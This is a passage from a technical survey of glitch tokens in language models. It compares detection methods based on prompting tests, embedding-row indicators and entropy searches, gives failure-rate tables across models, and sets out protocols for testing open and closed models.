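| Common words joined together | ByPrimaryKey | 8.0% | 2.9% | 20.0% |
| Letters that form no word | davidjl | 26.1% | 6.3% | 27.4% |
| No letters at all | ]!= | 36.4% | 47.6% | 5.0% |
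| Letters mixed with other characters | \GeneratedValue | 16.9% | 34.8% | 1.9% |
| Characters outside basic English text | réalis | 12.6% | 8.4% | 45.6% |

These types describe what a token looks like, not why it fails. The differences between the columns are probably largely due to the vocabularies, since a vocabulary with more code fragments gives a model more punctuation strings to fail on.

Li and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers into five symptoms:

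- a spelling mistake, such as "werden" for "wurden"
- a refusal or a statement that the model can't do the task
- an unrelated answer, such as "justice" for " davidjl"
- a repetition of the question, or a request for the missing string
- random characters in reply to a string of punctuation

On the repetition test, random characters were the most common symptom in every model, accounting for between 30% of failures in Llama 2 7B Chat and 80% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the length test, all failures count as unrelated answers, but only because the researchers put every wrong number in that category. Replies to glitch tokens averaged 199 tokens, compared with 59 for normal tokens.

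The categories are useful for recording results, but the list of 7,895 probably contains many well-trained tokens. Li and colleagues counted how often their glitch tokens occur in three collections of instructions and conversations. In one of them, Alpaca-52k, the glitch tokens of Vicuna 13B, a model derived from Llama, make up 6.7% of the tokens. The average over the seven models is 3.4%. Li and colleagues conclude that glitch tokens are frequent in real text, but the numbers are also a reason to doubt the definition, because tokens this common in ordinary text are unlikely to be rare in training text. One of Vicuna's glitch tokens is "doesn", the beginning of "doesn't". Vicuna spelled this token as "h-y-p-e-r-i-o-n".

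The overlap between models also suggests that a lack of training text did not cause most of the failures. Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 2 13B Chat have the same vocabulary and, according to Li and colleagues, the same training data, so a lack of training text should make largely the same tokens fail in both. But the two models share only 1,070 glitch tokens, an overlap of about 34%.

### GlitchQuiz

In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) introduced GlitchQuiz, a detection method they say was inspired by how people learn language. It keeps the tests of repetition, spelling and length but adds more wordings of the prompts. They report that it outperforms earlier detection methods, but that comparison depends on what counts as a correct detection, since a method that tests spelling and length will find tokens that a repetition test cannot.

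For the counts in *GlitchPatch*, Tang and colleagues gave every vocabulary entry one instruction per test.

| Test | Instruction | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Repeat the string | The output matches the target byte for byte |
| Spelling | Spell character by character | All characters appear in the right order |
| Length | Count the characters | The number in the reply equals the number of characters |

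A token counts as a glitch token if the model fails on it once, as in the earlier study. Decoding at temperature 0 with a fixed seed makes the result repeatable, but the result may still change if the prompt is worded differently.

Two of the settings probably raise the number of failures. Replies are limited to 64 tokens, and a separate letter usually takes at least one token, so the model may reach the limit before it finishes spelling a very long entry. Tang and colleagues also turned off "thinking", the working that the Qwen models write before an answer. A model that could first list the letters would probably count them more accurately.

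### From 556 to 22,026

The spelling and length tests account for nearly half of the 22,026 tokens counted as failures in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Without the length test the count falls to 16,579, and with only the repetition test it falls to 11,733. That is still 21 times Land and Bartolo's count of 556, even though both counts now come from repetition tests.

Land and Bartolo tested only a shortlist of the 2% of tokens that looked least trained, which held 2,540 tokens in Llama 3 8B. This saved computation and lost few detections, judging by their check on OLMo v1.7. Testing all 49,575 eligible tokens in that model confirmed 191, while testing only the top 2% confirmed 175. (The 178 given earlier for OLMo matches their count with a different indicator.) If the same proportion held for Llama 3, a full search would have raised the confirmed count from 556 to about 607.

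Land and Bartolo also left out unreachable tokens and partial-byte tokens, whereas Tang and colleagues included entries that are only part of a character and scored them by their bytes. Since 2,540 is 2% of 127,000, Land and Bartolo must have excluded about 1,250 entries. Even if all of these failed, the total number of failures would be under 1,900.

Most of the remaining gap of nearly 10,000 tokens must therefore come from the prompts, the threshold and the difference between the models. Land and Bartolo used three very repetitive prompts. One presents a device that copies its input exactly and shows the token almost 40 times before the model has to produce it. For each prompt they generated three tokens and recorded the probability of the target token at each position. They confirmed a failure only if

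max p(t) < 0.01

where the maximum covers all three positions in all three prompts. A single probability of 1% anywhere was enough to clear the token.

Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 30% and a wrong one 40%. At temperature 0 it writes the wrong token, so it fails the GlitchQuiz repetition test, but it passes easily by Land and Bartolo's rule. Their test finds tokens that the model can hardly be made to write, while the GlitchQuiz test finds strings that it gets wrong on one plain request.

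However, the smaller list can include tokens that aren't on the larger one. Land and Bartolo measure the probability of the token itself, so a model that can write the same string in smaller pieces would pass a comparison of the text but could fail the 1% rule. Their rule can also flag a well-trained token that the model reads but never writes. In the Jamba model, the marker for the start of a text clearly occurred in training, but the highest probability the model gave to writing it was about 0.00000001.

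The models differ too. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is a later release, with extra training to follow instructions. That training could make it better at repeating a string when asked, or more likely to correct it. To measure how much this matters, someone would have to run both tests on the same model.

### Rates in ten models

Tang and colleagues ran their three tests on the full vocabularies of ten models. The repetition column below gives their repetition-only counts divided by vocabulary size.

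| Model | Fails any test | Fails repetition | Share of glitch tokens that fail only length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 11.86% | 6.8% | 19.51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.38% | 7.8% | 15.05% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 12.50% | 7.0% | 20.86% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 13.20% | 7.9% | 16.72% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13.75% | 8.3% | 17.99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 14.20% | 7.4% | 23.02% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 15.80% | 8.6% | 21.75% |
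| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.17% | 9.1% | 24.73% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 18.42% | 9.0% | 27.20% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 19.50% | 9.6% | 29.49% |

Mistral 7B v0.2, released in 2024, has the highest rate, but newer models have rates nearly as high. Gemma 4 E4B, released in 2026, has a rate of 18.42%.

The models differ much less on repetition than on the combined definition, which suggests that part of the ranking reflects how well they spell and count. The two Llama models give the clearest comparison because they share a vocabulary. The larger one has 14% fewer repetition failures, but 56% fewer tokens that fail only the length test (2,390 against 5,447). A drop this uneven looks more like an improvement in counting than in handling rare tokens, though a bigger model may well handle those better too.

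Tang and colleagues argue that length failures are mostly specific to particular tokens, because at least 80% of the tokens in every vocabulary pass the length test. That pass rate rules out a complete inability to count, but a model could still count short, familiar strings correctly and make mistakes on longer ones. Comparing failing tokens with normal tokens of the same length would help distinguish the two explanations.

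Counting any failure also lets unrelated mistakes accumulate. Suppose a model makes a careless error on 3% of requests in each test, whatever the token, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one error in three tests is 1 − 0.97³, or about 8.7%. In a vocabulary of 128,256, that would label about 11,200 healthy tokens as glitch tokens. An evaluator should therefore report the three results separately. The real error rates are unknown, so this example doesn't estimate how many of the 22,026 are mistakes.

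### A protocol for one suspect token

An evaluator with a single suspicious string can do better than a mass search because they have time to run controls. Whether the model can repeat the token should determine whether it counts as a glitch token. Results from spelling and length tests are also worth recording, since they give more information about what the model knows.

The evaluator should word the repetition test in several ways. Tang and colleagues wrote four variants of each of their tests to choose between possible repairs, and their repetition variants work well here: repeat the string, extract it from a sentence, assign it to a label and recall it, and pick it from a list. If the list is numbered and the model answers with a number, it has to recognise the string but not write it. A model that chooses the right number but can't repeat the string probably has trouble writing the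 string rather than reading it.

A sensible rule is to require failure on at least three of the four wordings. With the same invented error rate of 3%, and if errors were independent, this rule would wrongly flag about 1 in 10,000 healthy tokens. Real errors on the same string are unlikely to be independent, so the true rate would be higher, but it should still be far below the rate for a single failure in three tests. Refusals need a separate count because they may have nothing to do with the token.

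The evaluator should test the string both with and without a leading space, since these are usually different tokens and only one may be faulty. In OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for example, "$PostalCodesNL" is a single token, but a space in front of it changes how the tokenizer splits it. Quotation marks can also merge with punctuation at the start of a string. The evaluator should therefore run the whole prompt through the tokenizer and check that the suspect token is there. A reply whose only error is a missing leading space shouldn't count as a failure if the model also drops the space from normal tokens.

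Testing a matched normal token shows whether the task itself is too hard. The match should be a common string that is also one token, with the same length, script and mixture of letters and punctuation. For "fortawesome", which has 11 letters, "application" is a reasonable match if the tokenizer stores it as one token. An ordinary word is a poor control for a string such as "]!=", because models may copy punctuation less reliably in general.

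The last control is re-splitting, which gives the model the same text as different tokens. This requires sending token numbers directly to the model. If the model fails on "fortawesome" as one token but succeeds when it receives "fort" and "awesome" with no space between them, the problem is the single token, not the string.

A failure after re-splitting is harder to interpret. Tang and colleagues replaced each glitch token with the two pieces that BPE had merged to make it, and this fixed only 38% to 44% of glitch tokens in three models. Re-splitting can also cause failures. When they deleted the merges that produce glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B, the normal token "Infrastructure" became three tokens and failed. Across the vocabulary, 6.5% of previously normal tokens failed at least one test after the deletion, as did 9.7% in Llama 3.1 8B. The matched token therefore needs to be re-split too.

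| Suspect token | Suspect re-split | Matched token | Matched token re-split | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes | The single token is at fault |
| Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes | The string is difficult, or its pieces are faulty too |
| Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails | Re-splitting causes failures of its own, so this control can't decide |
| Fails | Either | Fails | Either | The task or its wording is too hard |

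One matched token may be unusual, so using ten or twenty is better. If the model fails all four wordings with the suspect token but only 2 of 80 requests with 20 matched tokens, a general weakness at copying can't plausibly explain the result.

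## Finding suspect tokens from the tokenizer and the weights

Testing every entry in Llama 3's vocabulary with four wordings of the repetition test would take more than 500,000 prompts, not counting controls. When a model's weights are public, an evaluator can avoid most of these prompts by first ranking the entries by how poorly trained they look. Land and Bartolo check the tokenizer, compute an indicator of poor training from the weights, and then prompt the model with the highest-ranked candidates.

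### Checking the tokenizer

The tokenizer check doesn't need the model. The evaluator converts every vocabulary entry to text and back, which reveals the partial-byte and unreachable tokens. Wu and colleagues make the same check but put the character "«" in front of every string, because some tokenizers add or remove a space at the start of a text, which could make a reachable token look unreachable.

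The later steps exclude both groups, but the lists are still worth reading because they expose bugs unrelated to training. The Gemma and Yi models had special entries for HTML tags, but their tokenizers always split those tags into pieces. Google's Gemma team released a fix after learning of the bug. StarCoder2's vocabulary has no entry for the byte 0xF1, so when a text contains that byte, the tokenizer inserts the marker that normally ends a document. Inspecting the weights can't uncover this bug, because a missing entry has no row in them.

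Control markers, such as those for padding or the start of a text, also go on a separate list. Land and Bartolo often found signs of training even in markers that should never have occurred in the training text, such as the one for a masked word. The likely cause is that tutorials and code about language models contain these markers as plain text.

### Ranking the remaining entries

The indicator depends on whether the model has separate input and output tables or a single tied table. With separate tables, Land and Bartolo rank tokens by the length of their input rows, shortest first. For a token whose input row is x_i, with d numbers in it, the length is

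‖x_i‖ = √(x_i1² + x_i2² + … + x_id²)

In a tied model, the length of a row is a less reliable guide, but its direction is informative, since unused rows drift the same way. The evaluator takes a set R of tokens that are known to be unused and averages their rows:

u = (1/|R|) Σ_{i∈R} e_i

The indicator for each token is the cosine distance between its row e_i and this average:

C_i = 1 − (e_i · u) / (‖e_i‖ ‖u‖)

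A value of 0 means the two vectors point the same way, 1 means they are at right angles, and 2 means they point in opposite directions. Suppose that u is (−0.6, −0.8), the row for "jomu" is (−1.1, −1.5) and the row for "job" is (0.9, −0.3). The distance is about 0.0001 for "jomu" and 1.32 for "job", so "jomu" goes to the top of the list. Its row is nearly twice as long as u, but length doesn't affect cosine distance.

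The set R can come from reserved entries, padding rows past the end of the vocabulary, or byte values that UTF-8 never uses. Developers who train their own model can also add dummy tokens for this purpose. *MUTANT* (2025), which compares tokenizers for Indian languages, does this with a tied model.

The dummy tokens in *MUTANT* never occur in the training text, and u is the average of their rows. In *From Where Words Come*, Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026) also reserve unused tokens, three in each of their small code models. They reason that the rows of these tokens don't change during training, which is true for an input table without weight decay. Output rows do change, and the cosine indicator works only because the rows of unused tokens change together.

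More reference tokens give a better average, because averaging n rows shrinks their random starting values to about 1/√n of their original size but keeps the drift they share. With three tokens, 58% of the random part is left, and with 243, only 6%. The evaluator should also check that nobody has edited the reference rows. Rows that are all zero or all identical, like the reserved ones in MiniCPM5, don't reliably show where training would have pushed them.

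Unused tokens also share a direction in a more recent family of tied models. *To See the Unseen* (2026) compares unused tokens with 100 randomly chosen used ones in four sizes of Gemma 3. In every size, the unused rows resemble one another more than the used rows do. But if all the rows in a model resemble one another, the unused ones stand out less. Land and Bartolo noticed this in the first Gemma models and tried two corrections: subtracting the average row, and removing the direction in which the rows vary most. In Gemma 2B, the number of confirmed failures was 3,161 without correction, 3,310 with the first correction and 2,889 with the second. In Gemma 7B, it stayed at about 800 with either correction, and Land and Bartolo kept the simpler formula.

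### How many failures the shortlist catches

The last step is to verify the top 2% of the ranking by prompting, using the 1% rule. Land and Bartolo checked the whole procedure on OLMo v1.7, for which they could get each token's training count. The indicators tracked these counts across ten orders of magnitude. The 191 failures from their full search of 49,575 tokens divide as follows.

| | Shortlist | Everything else |
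|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 993 | 48,582 |
| Confirmed failures | 175 | 16 |
| Failure rate | 17.6% | 0.03% |

The shortlist catches 175 of all 191 failures, a recall of 92%. With three prompts per token, testing the shortlist takes 2,979 prompts, and testing the full vocabulary takes 148,725. At ten prompts a second, the shortlist takes five minutes and the full vocabulary about four hours. For a single small model, it may be reasonable to spend four hours to find the other 16 tokens. The time saved matters more for a very large model, or for a developer who wants to test many versions during training.

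The 92% comes from a single model, which was a favourable case because its developers applied weight decay to the embeddings. The figure also covers only failures under the 1% rule.

A fixed cutoff of 2% also limits how many failures the procedure can find. In Qwen1.5 32B, 2,450 of the 2,966 shortlisted tokens failed, so there are probably more failures beyond the cutoff. A better rule is to work down the ranking in batches of a few hundred and stop when a batch contains hardly any failures.

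### Why the counts differ so much

The results for seven models show how much the tokenizer's origin matters. The percentages in the last column are shares of the whole vocabulary.

| Model | Origin of the tokenizer | Confirmed / tested | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Built on the model's training dataset | 10 / 993 | 0.02% |
| StableLM2 12B | OpenAI's, slightly modified | 138 / 1,997 | 0.14% |
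| StarCoder2 15B | Built for the same code project | 128 / 968 | 0.26% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX's | 178 / 993 | 0.35% |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2's | 200 / 999 | 0.40% |
| Llama 3 8B | OpenAI's, with 28,000 additions | 556 / 2,540 | 0.43% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | OpenAI's, extended to over 150,000 entries | 2,450 / 2,966 | 1.62% |

The top and bottom of the table fit the explanation that failures arise when the tokenizer and the model are trained on different text. Land and Bartolo consider this the most important factor apart from vocabulary size. But StableLM2, Llama 3 and Qwen1.5 all start from the same OpenAI tokenizer and their counts differ by a factor of 18, so borrowing a tokenizer can't explain the differences by itself.

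The entries that developers added probably explain much of the difference. Qwen's additions include archaic Chinese characters and Korean syllables that are valid but don't occur in normal text. Chizhov and colleagues found a similar pattern in a later model, Qwen2.5 Coder 3B. Of the 2% of its tokens that looked least trained, 93% were non-Latin words or characters. In StarCoder2 3B, under 3% of the equivalent tokens were non-Latin, and the largest group, at 44%, was variable and function names or parts of them. Qwen's developers also used different training text from the other two models, so some of the inherited entries may be less well trained too.

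StarCoder2 has many failing tokens even though its developers built the tokenizer for the same project as the model, partly because some entries came from a single document. When the tokenizer's training text is available, an evaluator can look for such entries before anyone trains a model. Chizhov and colleagues counted how many code repositories contained each merge and found that merges confined to very few repositories mostly produced tokens that later looked under-trained. "FHIR", for instance, came from a single PHP project. The count misses leftover fragments such as "verride" and "urrent", because the full words "override" and "current" are common across repositories.

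Differences in how developers clean text can also leave tokens untrained. Many of the tokens that fail in Mistral's models are punctuation followed by a carriage return, an invisible character that Windows programs put at the end of each line. In GPT-2, the carriage return itself looks untrained, and so does the tab. Land and Bartolo suspect that the developers cleaned the training text differently from the text that users enter. Such tokens are more worrying for an evaluator than a forum username, since anyone could enter them by pasting text from a file.

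The counts also vary between models that share a tokenizer. Gemma 2B has 3,161 confirmed failures and Gemma 7B has 800. Cohere's Command R has 306, and the larger Command R+ has 75. Larger models don't always have fewer failures, though. Llama 2 70B has 32, while the 7B version has 20. Jamba has only 6, but that count may be misleading. The model often gives the expected token a probability unusually close to 1, so its tokens may clear the 1% threshold for reasons unrelated to how well they were trained.

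### Where the indicators fail

Row length works best when developers apply weight decay to every row of the input table. The first OLMo model's developers applied none to the embeddings, so its unused rows did not shrink towards zero, and Land and Bartolo had to use the output rows instead. In GPT-NeoX and Pythia, decay affects only the rows that a batch uses, so an unused row keeps its starting length. Unused rows are still enough shorter than trained ones for length to be a good predictor.

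A histogram of the indicator's values shows whether the indicator is working. In most of the models that Land and Bartolo examined, the histogram has one large peak for ordinary tokens and a smaller one near zero for under-trained tokens. If the small peak is missing, the evaluator should try the other indicator before concluding that the vocabulary has no under-trained tokens.

An indicator based on output rows will wrongly flag tokens that occur only as input, such as the marker for the start of a text, because their output rows look unused. The prompting test will seem to confirm the result. In a model with separate input and output tables, the evaluator can catch this error by checking the length of the input row. A tied model has no separate input row, so the evaluator needs to know what the token is for.

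Row length is also a poor substitute for direction in models that require the cosine indicator. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (2026) examines 97 tokens that failed prompting in one such model. Of these, 50 were in the tenth of the vocabulary with the shortest rows. That is about five times as many as expected by chance, but an evaluator who tested only that tenth would have missed the other 47.

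### Estimating how often a model saw each byte

The procedure sets aside partial-byte tokens, although a model needs them to read any character without its own token. In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Zhang and colleagues use row lengths to estimate how much training the 256 single-byte tokens received.

They used the padding rows as a baseline. They then ran 540 MB of public text in 33 languages through each model's tokenizer to estimate how common ordinary tokens are, and plotted frequency against row length. They estimated a byte token's frequency as the median frequency of the ordinary tokens whose row length was within 0.01 of its own.

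In all four models, the only byte tokens that looked untrained were the 13 whose values cannot occur in valid UTF-8. The method also gave sensible results for the bytes 0xF1 to 0xF3, which never occurred in the 540 MB text sample. In Qwen3.8-27B, their rows have lengths of 0.70 to 0.95, well above the 0.23 of the padding rows, so they must have occurred in its training data.

The frequency estimates are less dependable. For the bytes above 0x7F, which make up non-English characters, the typical estimate was within about 12% of the frequency in the text sample for MiniMax-M3.1-Flash and within a factor of four for Qwen3.8-27B. For Qwen3.5-9B and MiniCPM5-2B, it was 50 to 60 times too low. This is because the most frequent tokens have somewhat shorter rows than moderately frequent ones. In Qwen3.5-9B, typical row length peaks at 0.96 for tokens that occur about once in 180,000, then falls to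 0.79 for tokens that occur once in 560. Three of the four models show the same drop, so the steady relationship in OLMo isn't universal.

Even at 0.79, a very common token has a row four times as long as an untrained one in that model, so row length can still separate trained bytes from untrained ones. The method is therefore the best choice for byte tokens, as long as the evaluator doesn't rely much on the exact frequencies. It can't show whether the model handles a particular character well. A byte may be common in training because it appears in rare Chinese characters, and the model may still have learned little about how Amharic, which uses some of the same bytes, uses it.

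### The "secret dictionary" score

Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, proposes a score that uses only the output table and needs no reference tokens. It starts from the singular value decomposition, which rewrites a table W as a product of three matrices:

W = U S Qᵀ

The columns of Q are directions at right angles to one another, and S holds a number for each direction that measures how much of the table lies along it. The score for token v adds up the size of its contribution in every direction:

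WPS(v) = Σ_k S_k |U_vk|

Tokens with low scores are suspect. Miyashita sets the cutoff at two standard deviations below the average. This gave 9,819 candidates in GPT-OSS-120B (4.9% of the vocabulary), 5,543 in Gemma-2-2B and 5,885 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

The score is closely related to row length. Since WQ = US, S_k U_vk is the coordinate of row v along direction k. The row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates, while its score is the sum of the coordinates' absolute values. A row with coordinates 3 and 4 has a length of 5 and a score of 7. The two measures can rank some tokens differently, but a very short row always gets a low score. This is a reason for caution, because Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation between output row length and frequency among ordinary tokens in Qwen3.8-27B.

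The candidates in GPT-OSS-120B look plausible. They include reserved entries, phrases from Chinese lottery spam and "植物百科通", a glitch token that users had already reported. In Gemma, the lowest scores mostly belong to single characters and control characters that seem to duplicate other entries. Qwen's lowest group includes the common Thai words for "that", "have" and "all". The tokenizer may never produce those entries, or their scores may be misleading. Checking whether the tokenizer produces them would help to determine which.

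Miyashita did not prompt the models with the candidates and says the score still needs testing against labelled glitch tokens. For now, the score is most useful for a quick check of a tied model with no known unused tokens. In a model with separate input and output tables, input row length is just as easy to compute, and much better evidence supports it.

### Searching with the model's own answers

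Li and colleagues' tool, GlitchHunter, relies on glitch tokens lying close together in the embedding space. It links each token to its 50 nearest neighbours, with stronger links for closer ones, and divides the network into clusters. It then tests a random 5% of each cluster and discards the clusters in which no sampled token fails. It repeats the process on the remaining tokens until a round removes nothing.

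On eight models, GlitchHunter processed an average of 0.54 million tokens, compared with 2.03 million for a search of the whole vocabulary. Its individual running times average about 83 minutes, and those of the full search average 365. (The paper gives GlitchHunter's average as 72 minutes, which doesn't match the individual times.) On average, 99.44% of the tokens it reported were glitch tokens, and it found 63.20% of all glitch tokens.

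The first of these percentages is surprisingly high, because the published algorithm returns whole clusters after testing only a sample of each, and those clusters would probably include some normal tokens. The comparison also has a problem. Li and colleagues report that choosing half of the vocabulary at random found 39% of the glitch tokens, when it should find about half. A recall of 63% is less impressive compared with 50%, although GlitchHunter flags far fewer normal tokens than a random half would.

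GlitchHunter's 63% recall can't be compared directly with the 92% for OLMo, because the models and tests differ. Many of the tokens that Li and colleagues count as glitch tokens are probably well trained, so there is no reason to expect them to cluster with unused ones. GlitchHunter makes most sense when an evaluator has no reliable indicator, wants few false alarms, and can accept missing more than a third of the failures.

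GlitchMiner, by Wu and colleagues, looks for tokens that make the model uncertain. It asks the model to repeat a token, supplies the start of the answer and measures the entropy of the model's prediction for what comes next:

H(t) = −Σ_v P(v) log P(v)

The sum covers every token v the model could write. If the model gives one token a probability of 97% and three others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. If it gives each of the four tokens 25%, the entropy is 1.39.

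Computing H for every token would require running the model on the whole vocabulary, so GlitchMiner estimates it. It starts from a token t₀, computes the entropy and its gradient with respect to the embedding, and takes the 32 nearest tokens. For each of these, it predicts the entropy by assuming that it changes in a straight line:

H(t) ≈ H(t₀) + ∇H(t₀) · (e_t − e_t₀)

GlitchMiner then runs the model on the eight tokens with the highest predicted entropy, tests whether the model can repeat them, and continues from the one with the highest measured entropy. The straight-line estimate is only accurate over short distances, so the search stays among near neighbours. A token counts as a glitch token if the model fails to repeat it with three different prompts.

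Across ten models, the first 1,000 tokens that GlitchMiner selected included an average of 612 glitch tokens, and the first 2,000 included an average of 980. Wu and colleagues report that these numbers are 10.5% and 10.7% higher than the best earlier results, which would put the earlier figure for 1,000 tokens at about 554. This is a modest gain for a search that has to compute gradients through the whole model, when an indicator only has to read one or two tables of weights.

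High entropy is also an imperfect sign of failure. A model that always replaces a token with the same wrong word may give that word a high probability. Entropy would then be low and wouldn't guide the search towards the token, though the search could still find it among the neighbours of another token. GlitchMiner is the better choice when row length and direction don't separate the tokens clearly, or when the evaluator wants to find any failure to repeat a string, not only those caused by too little training.

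The evaluator can estimate how much any shortlist missed by testing a random sample of the tokens left out. If none of n sampled tokens fails, the failure rate among the left-out tokens is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For Llama 3 8B, if 3,000 sampled tokens all passed, this bound would be about 126 of the 125,716 tokens outside the shortlist.

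## Testing a closed model through prompts alone

Without access to a model's weights, an evaluator can't rank its vocabulary by row length or direction. Prompts can still expose glitch tokens, but the evaluator has to find candidates another way. Failures are also harder to interpret, because the provider may run filters and other software between the model and the user.

### Candidates without weights

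The best source of candidate glitch tokens is the tokenizer, which is often public even when the model is not. Providers charge by the token, and *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the organisations behind several major models have published their tokenizers to make token counts transparent.

An evaluator who has the tokenizer can look for long tokens nested inside even longer ones, since the shorter tokens are likely to be leftover fragments. Land and Bartolo did this with the tokenizer that Anthropic had released for Claude 2, which contains "TrileptonPatTuple" inside "TrileptonPatTupleMC" and "BFrontend" inside "DVBFrontend". Claude 2.1 mishandled some of these fragments, but none caused failures in the Claude 3 models. Anthropic had warned in its code that the old tokenizer was not accurate for Claude 3, so the fragments were probably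 no longer single tokens.

Suspect tokens can also come from an open model that shares the closed model's tokenizer. Qwen1.5 and StableLM2 build on OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so Land and Bartolo already had a list, including "useRalative" and "$PostalCodesNL". All the OpenAI models older than GPT-4o copied many of these tokens incorrectly, and some then couldn't tell their incorrect copy from the original.

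The same method can reveal which model a provider is running. Mistral's "medium" model, available only through its API, could not repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2. This supported evidence from a leaked early version that Mistral had built the model on Llama 2 70B.

For these tests, Land and Bartolo asked the model to reformat a list of "passwords" in Python code, one per line, without changing them. They sometimes put a label such as "Mistral:" before the suspect string, partly so that the password didn't start with a space. They found that this prompt produced fewer false alarms than other formats, perhaps because passwords often look strange, so a model is less likely to correct one.

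If the provider hasn't published the tokenizer, recovering it by prompting is possible but slow. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes an attack that uses the limit on how much text a model can read at once. The attacker states a fact, repeats a string many times and then asks about the fact. If the string is one token, the fact still fits within the limit and the model can answer, but if it is two tokens, the filler is twice as long and pushes the fact out. Recovering GPT-2's vocabulary took 819,869,857 queries, which would take about two and a half years at ten a second. To check a single suspected token, it is much easier to add the string to a prompt and see whether the billed token count rises by one.

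### Scanning the whole vocabulary

Waligóra (2024), in *AnomaLLMy*, scanned the whole GPT-4 vocabulary for $24.39. He asked the model to repeat each token and recorded the five most likely first tokens of the reply, with their probabilities. On average, GPT-4 gave its top choice a probability of 97.85%. A token became a candidate if it met any of these conditions:

- the entropy of the top five predictions was above 1.0
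- tokens outside the top five had a combined probability above 10%
- the top two predictions were less than 50 percentage points apart

Waligóra then repeated the request ten times for each of the 1,621 candidates, at temperature 1. GPT-4 gave at least one wrong answer for 478 of them, and mostly wrong answers for 413 of those. The other 1,143 candidates were false alarms, often because the model split its probability between versions with different spaces or capitals.

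Like GlitchMiner's entropy search, this scan can miss cases where the model confidently outputs a different token from the one requested. Checking whether the top prediction matched the requested token would catch these cases without extra queries.

Waligóra also used the glitch token "atrigesimal" as a function name in a short C program. GPT-4 correctly gave the program's output as 42 but used five different wrong names for the function. Adding a space before "atrigesimal" makes the tokenizer split it into three tokens, and the string is no longer anomalous. An evaluator can therefore sometimes run the re-splitting control with ordinary text, without sending token numbers.

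*Anomalous tokens in DeepSeek V3 and R1*, which Willison (2025) described on his blog, tested the two models through their API. DeepSeek had published the weights, but the survey used only the tokenizer and prompts. It removed entries with non-standard characters, which cut the vocabulary from 128,000 tokens to 70,698, and asked V3 twice to repeat each remaining token, with slightly different formatting each time. The anomalous tokens carried over to R1, a reasoning model built on V3.

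V3 read " Nameeee" as symbols, emoji or acronyms containing an M. Many of the other tokens it failed on were words in Cebuano and other Philippine languages. For example, it sometimes replaced "kasarangang", which means "moderate", with "°C" or "temperature". The survey attributes this to Cebuano Wikipedia, where "moderate" often describes temperatures. Like " Leilan" in GPT-3, this token may be only partly trained.

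The survey missed some failures. A commenter pointed out that "_POSTSUPERSCRIPT" is a single token on its own but splits into smaller pieces inside quotation marks, so a quoted request doesn't test the token. DeepSeek's chat page removes leading and trailing spaces from messages, so testing " Nameeee" alone requires the API. Another commenter noted that most of the discarded entries become normal text when decoded, so the survey left out nearly half of the vocabulary unnecessarily. The survey also found that V3 and R1 can repeat themselves endlessly even when the conversation contains no glitch token, so a repetition loop is weak evidence that a particular token is a glitch token.

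### From gpt-oss to GPT-5

OpenAI's open model gpt-oss uses the same tokenizer as GPT-4o and GPT-5, with about 200,000 entries. In September 2025, a researcher searched gpt-oss's embedding table for tokens that GPT-5 might mishandle. About 936 rows had lengths of only around 2, but nearly all of them belonged to reserved markers or single bytes. The longest rows mostly belonged to common English tokens such as " accordingly" (246.7) and " code" (243.7). But among tokens with characters outside basic English, the longest rows included Abkhaz words and phrases from Chinese gambling and pornography sites, with lengths of about 195 to 214.

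At least some of these tokens cause failures. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 replied with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The reply suggests that the token's embedding held some information about the word's meaning, but not enough to identify the word or even its language.

The researcher then took the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest rows and asked five models to translate each token and name its language, four times per model, but the published results list 49 tokens. Claude 4 always answered correctly, which shows that the phrases can be translated.

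| Model | Right all four times | Right one to three times | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18 | 12 | 19 |
| GPT-5 mini | 4 | 13 | 32 |
| GPT-5 nano | 8 | 13 | 28 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 12 | 19 | 18 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 10 | 13 | 26 |

GPT-5 correctly translated every time five tokens that gpt-oss-120B never got right. The open model is therefore useful for finding candidates, but it can't replace testing the closed one.

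A consistently correct translation is good evidence that a token occurred in training, since its row contains no spelling that the model could use to work out the meaning. A failure is weaker evidence that the token didn't occur, because a few occurrences may teach a model very little. The models recognised tokens more often when the strings had more search results on GitHub, a code-sharing site (rank correlation 0.448). Some GitHub repositories contain spam or lists of blocked phrases, but the correlation doesn't prove that OpenAI's training text came from them.

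A reader objected that row length reflects many factors and that only experiments on the training process could separate them. The reader also pointed out that treating short rows as those of unused tokens, shrunk during training, assumes a particular kind of weight decay and separate input and output tables. These are fair objections to using length to measure how often a model saw a token. They matter less for the translation results, since length only determined which tokens to test. But without a comparison group of Chinese tokens with shorter rows, those results can't show whether long rows make failure more or less likely.

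It is unclear why the spam tokens have such long rows. Miyashita found groups of similar phrases along dominant directions of the output table in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and concluded that they were over-represented in the training text. The spam phrases may also be over-represented in gpt-oss's training text, but a model should usually be able to translate a phrase that appeared often in training. Spam could be an exception if the phrases appear mainly in lists of other spam, where a token is updated many times but the surrounding text gives little information about its meaning.

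### Chinese spam in OpenAI's vocabulary

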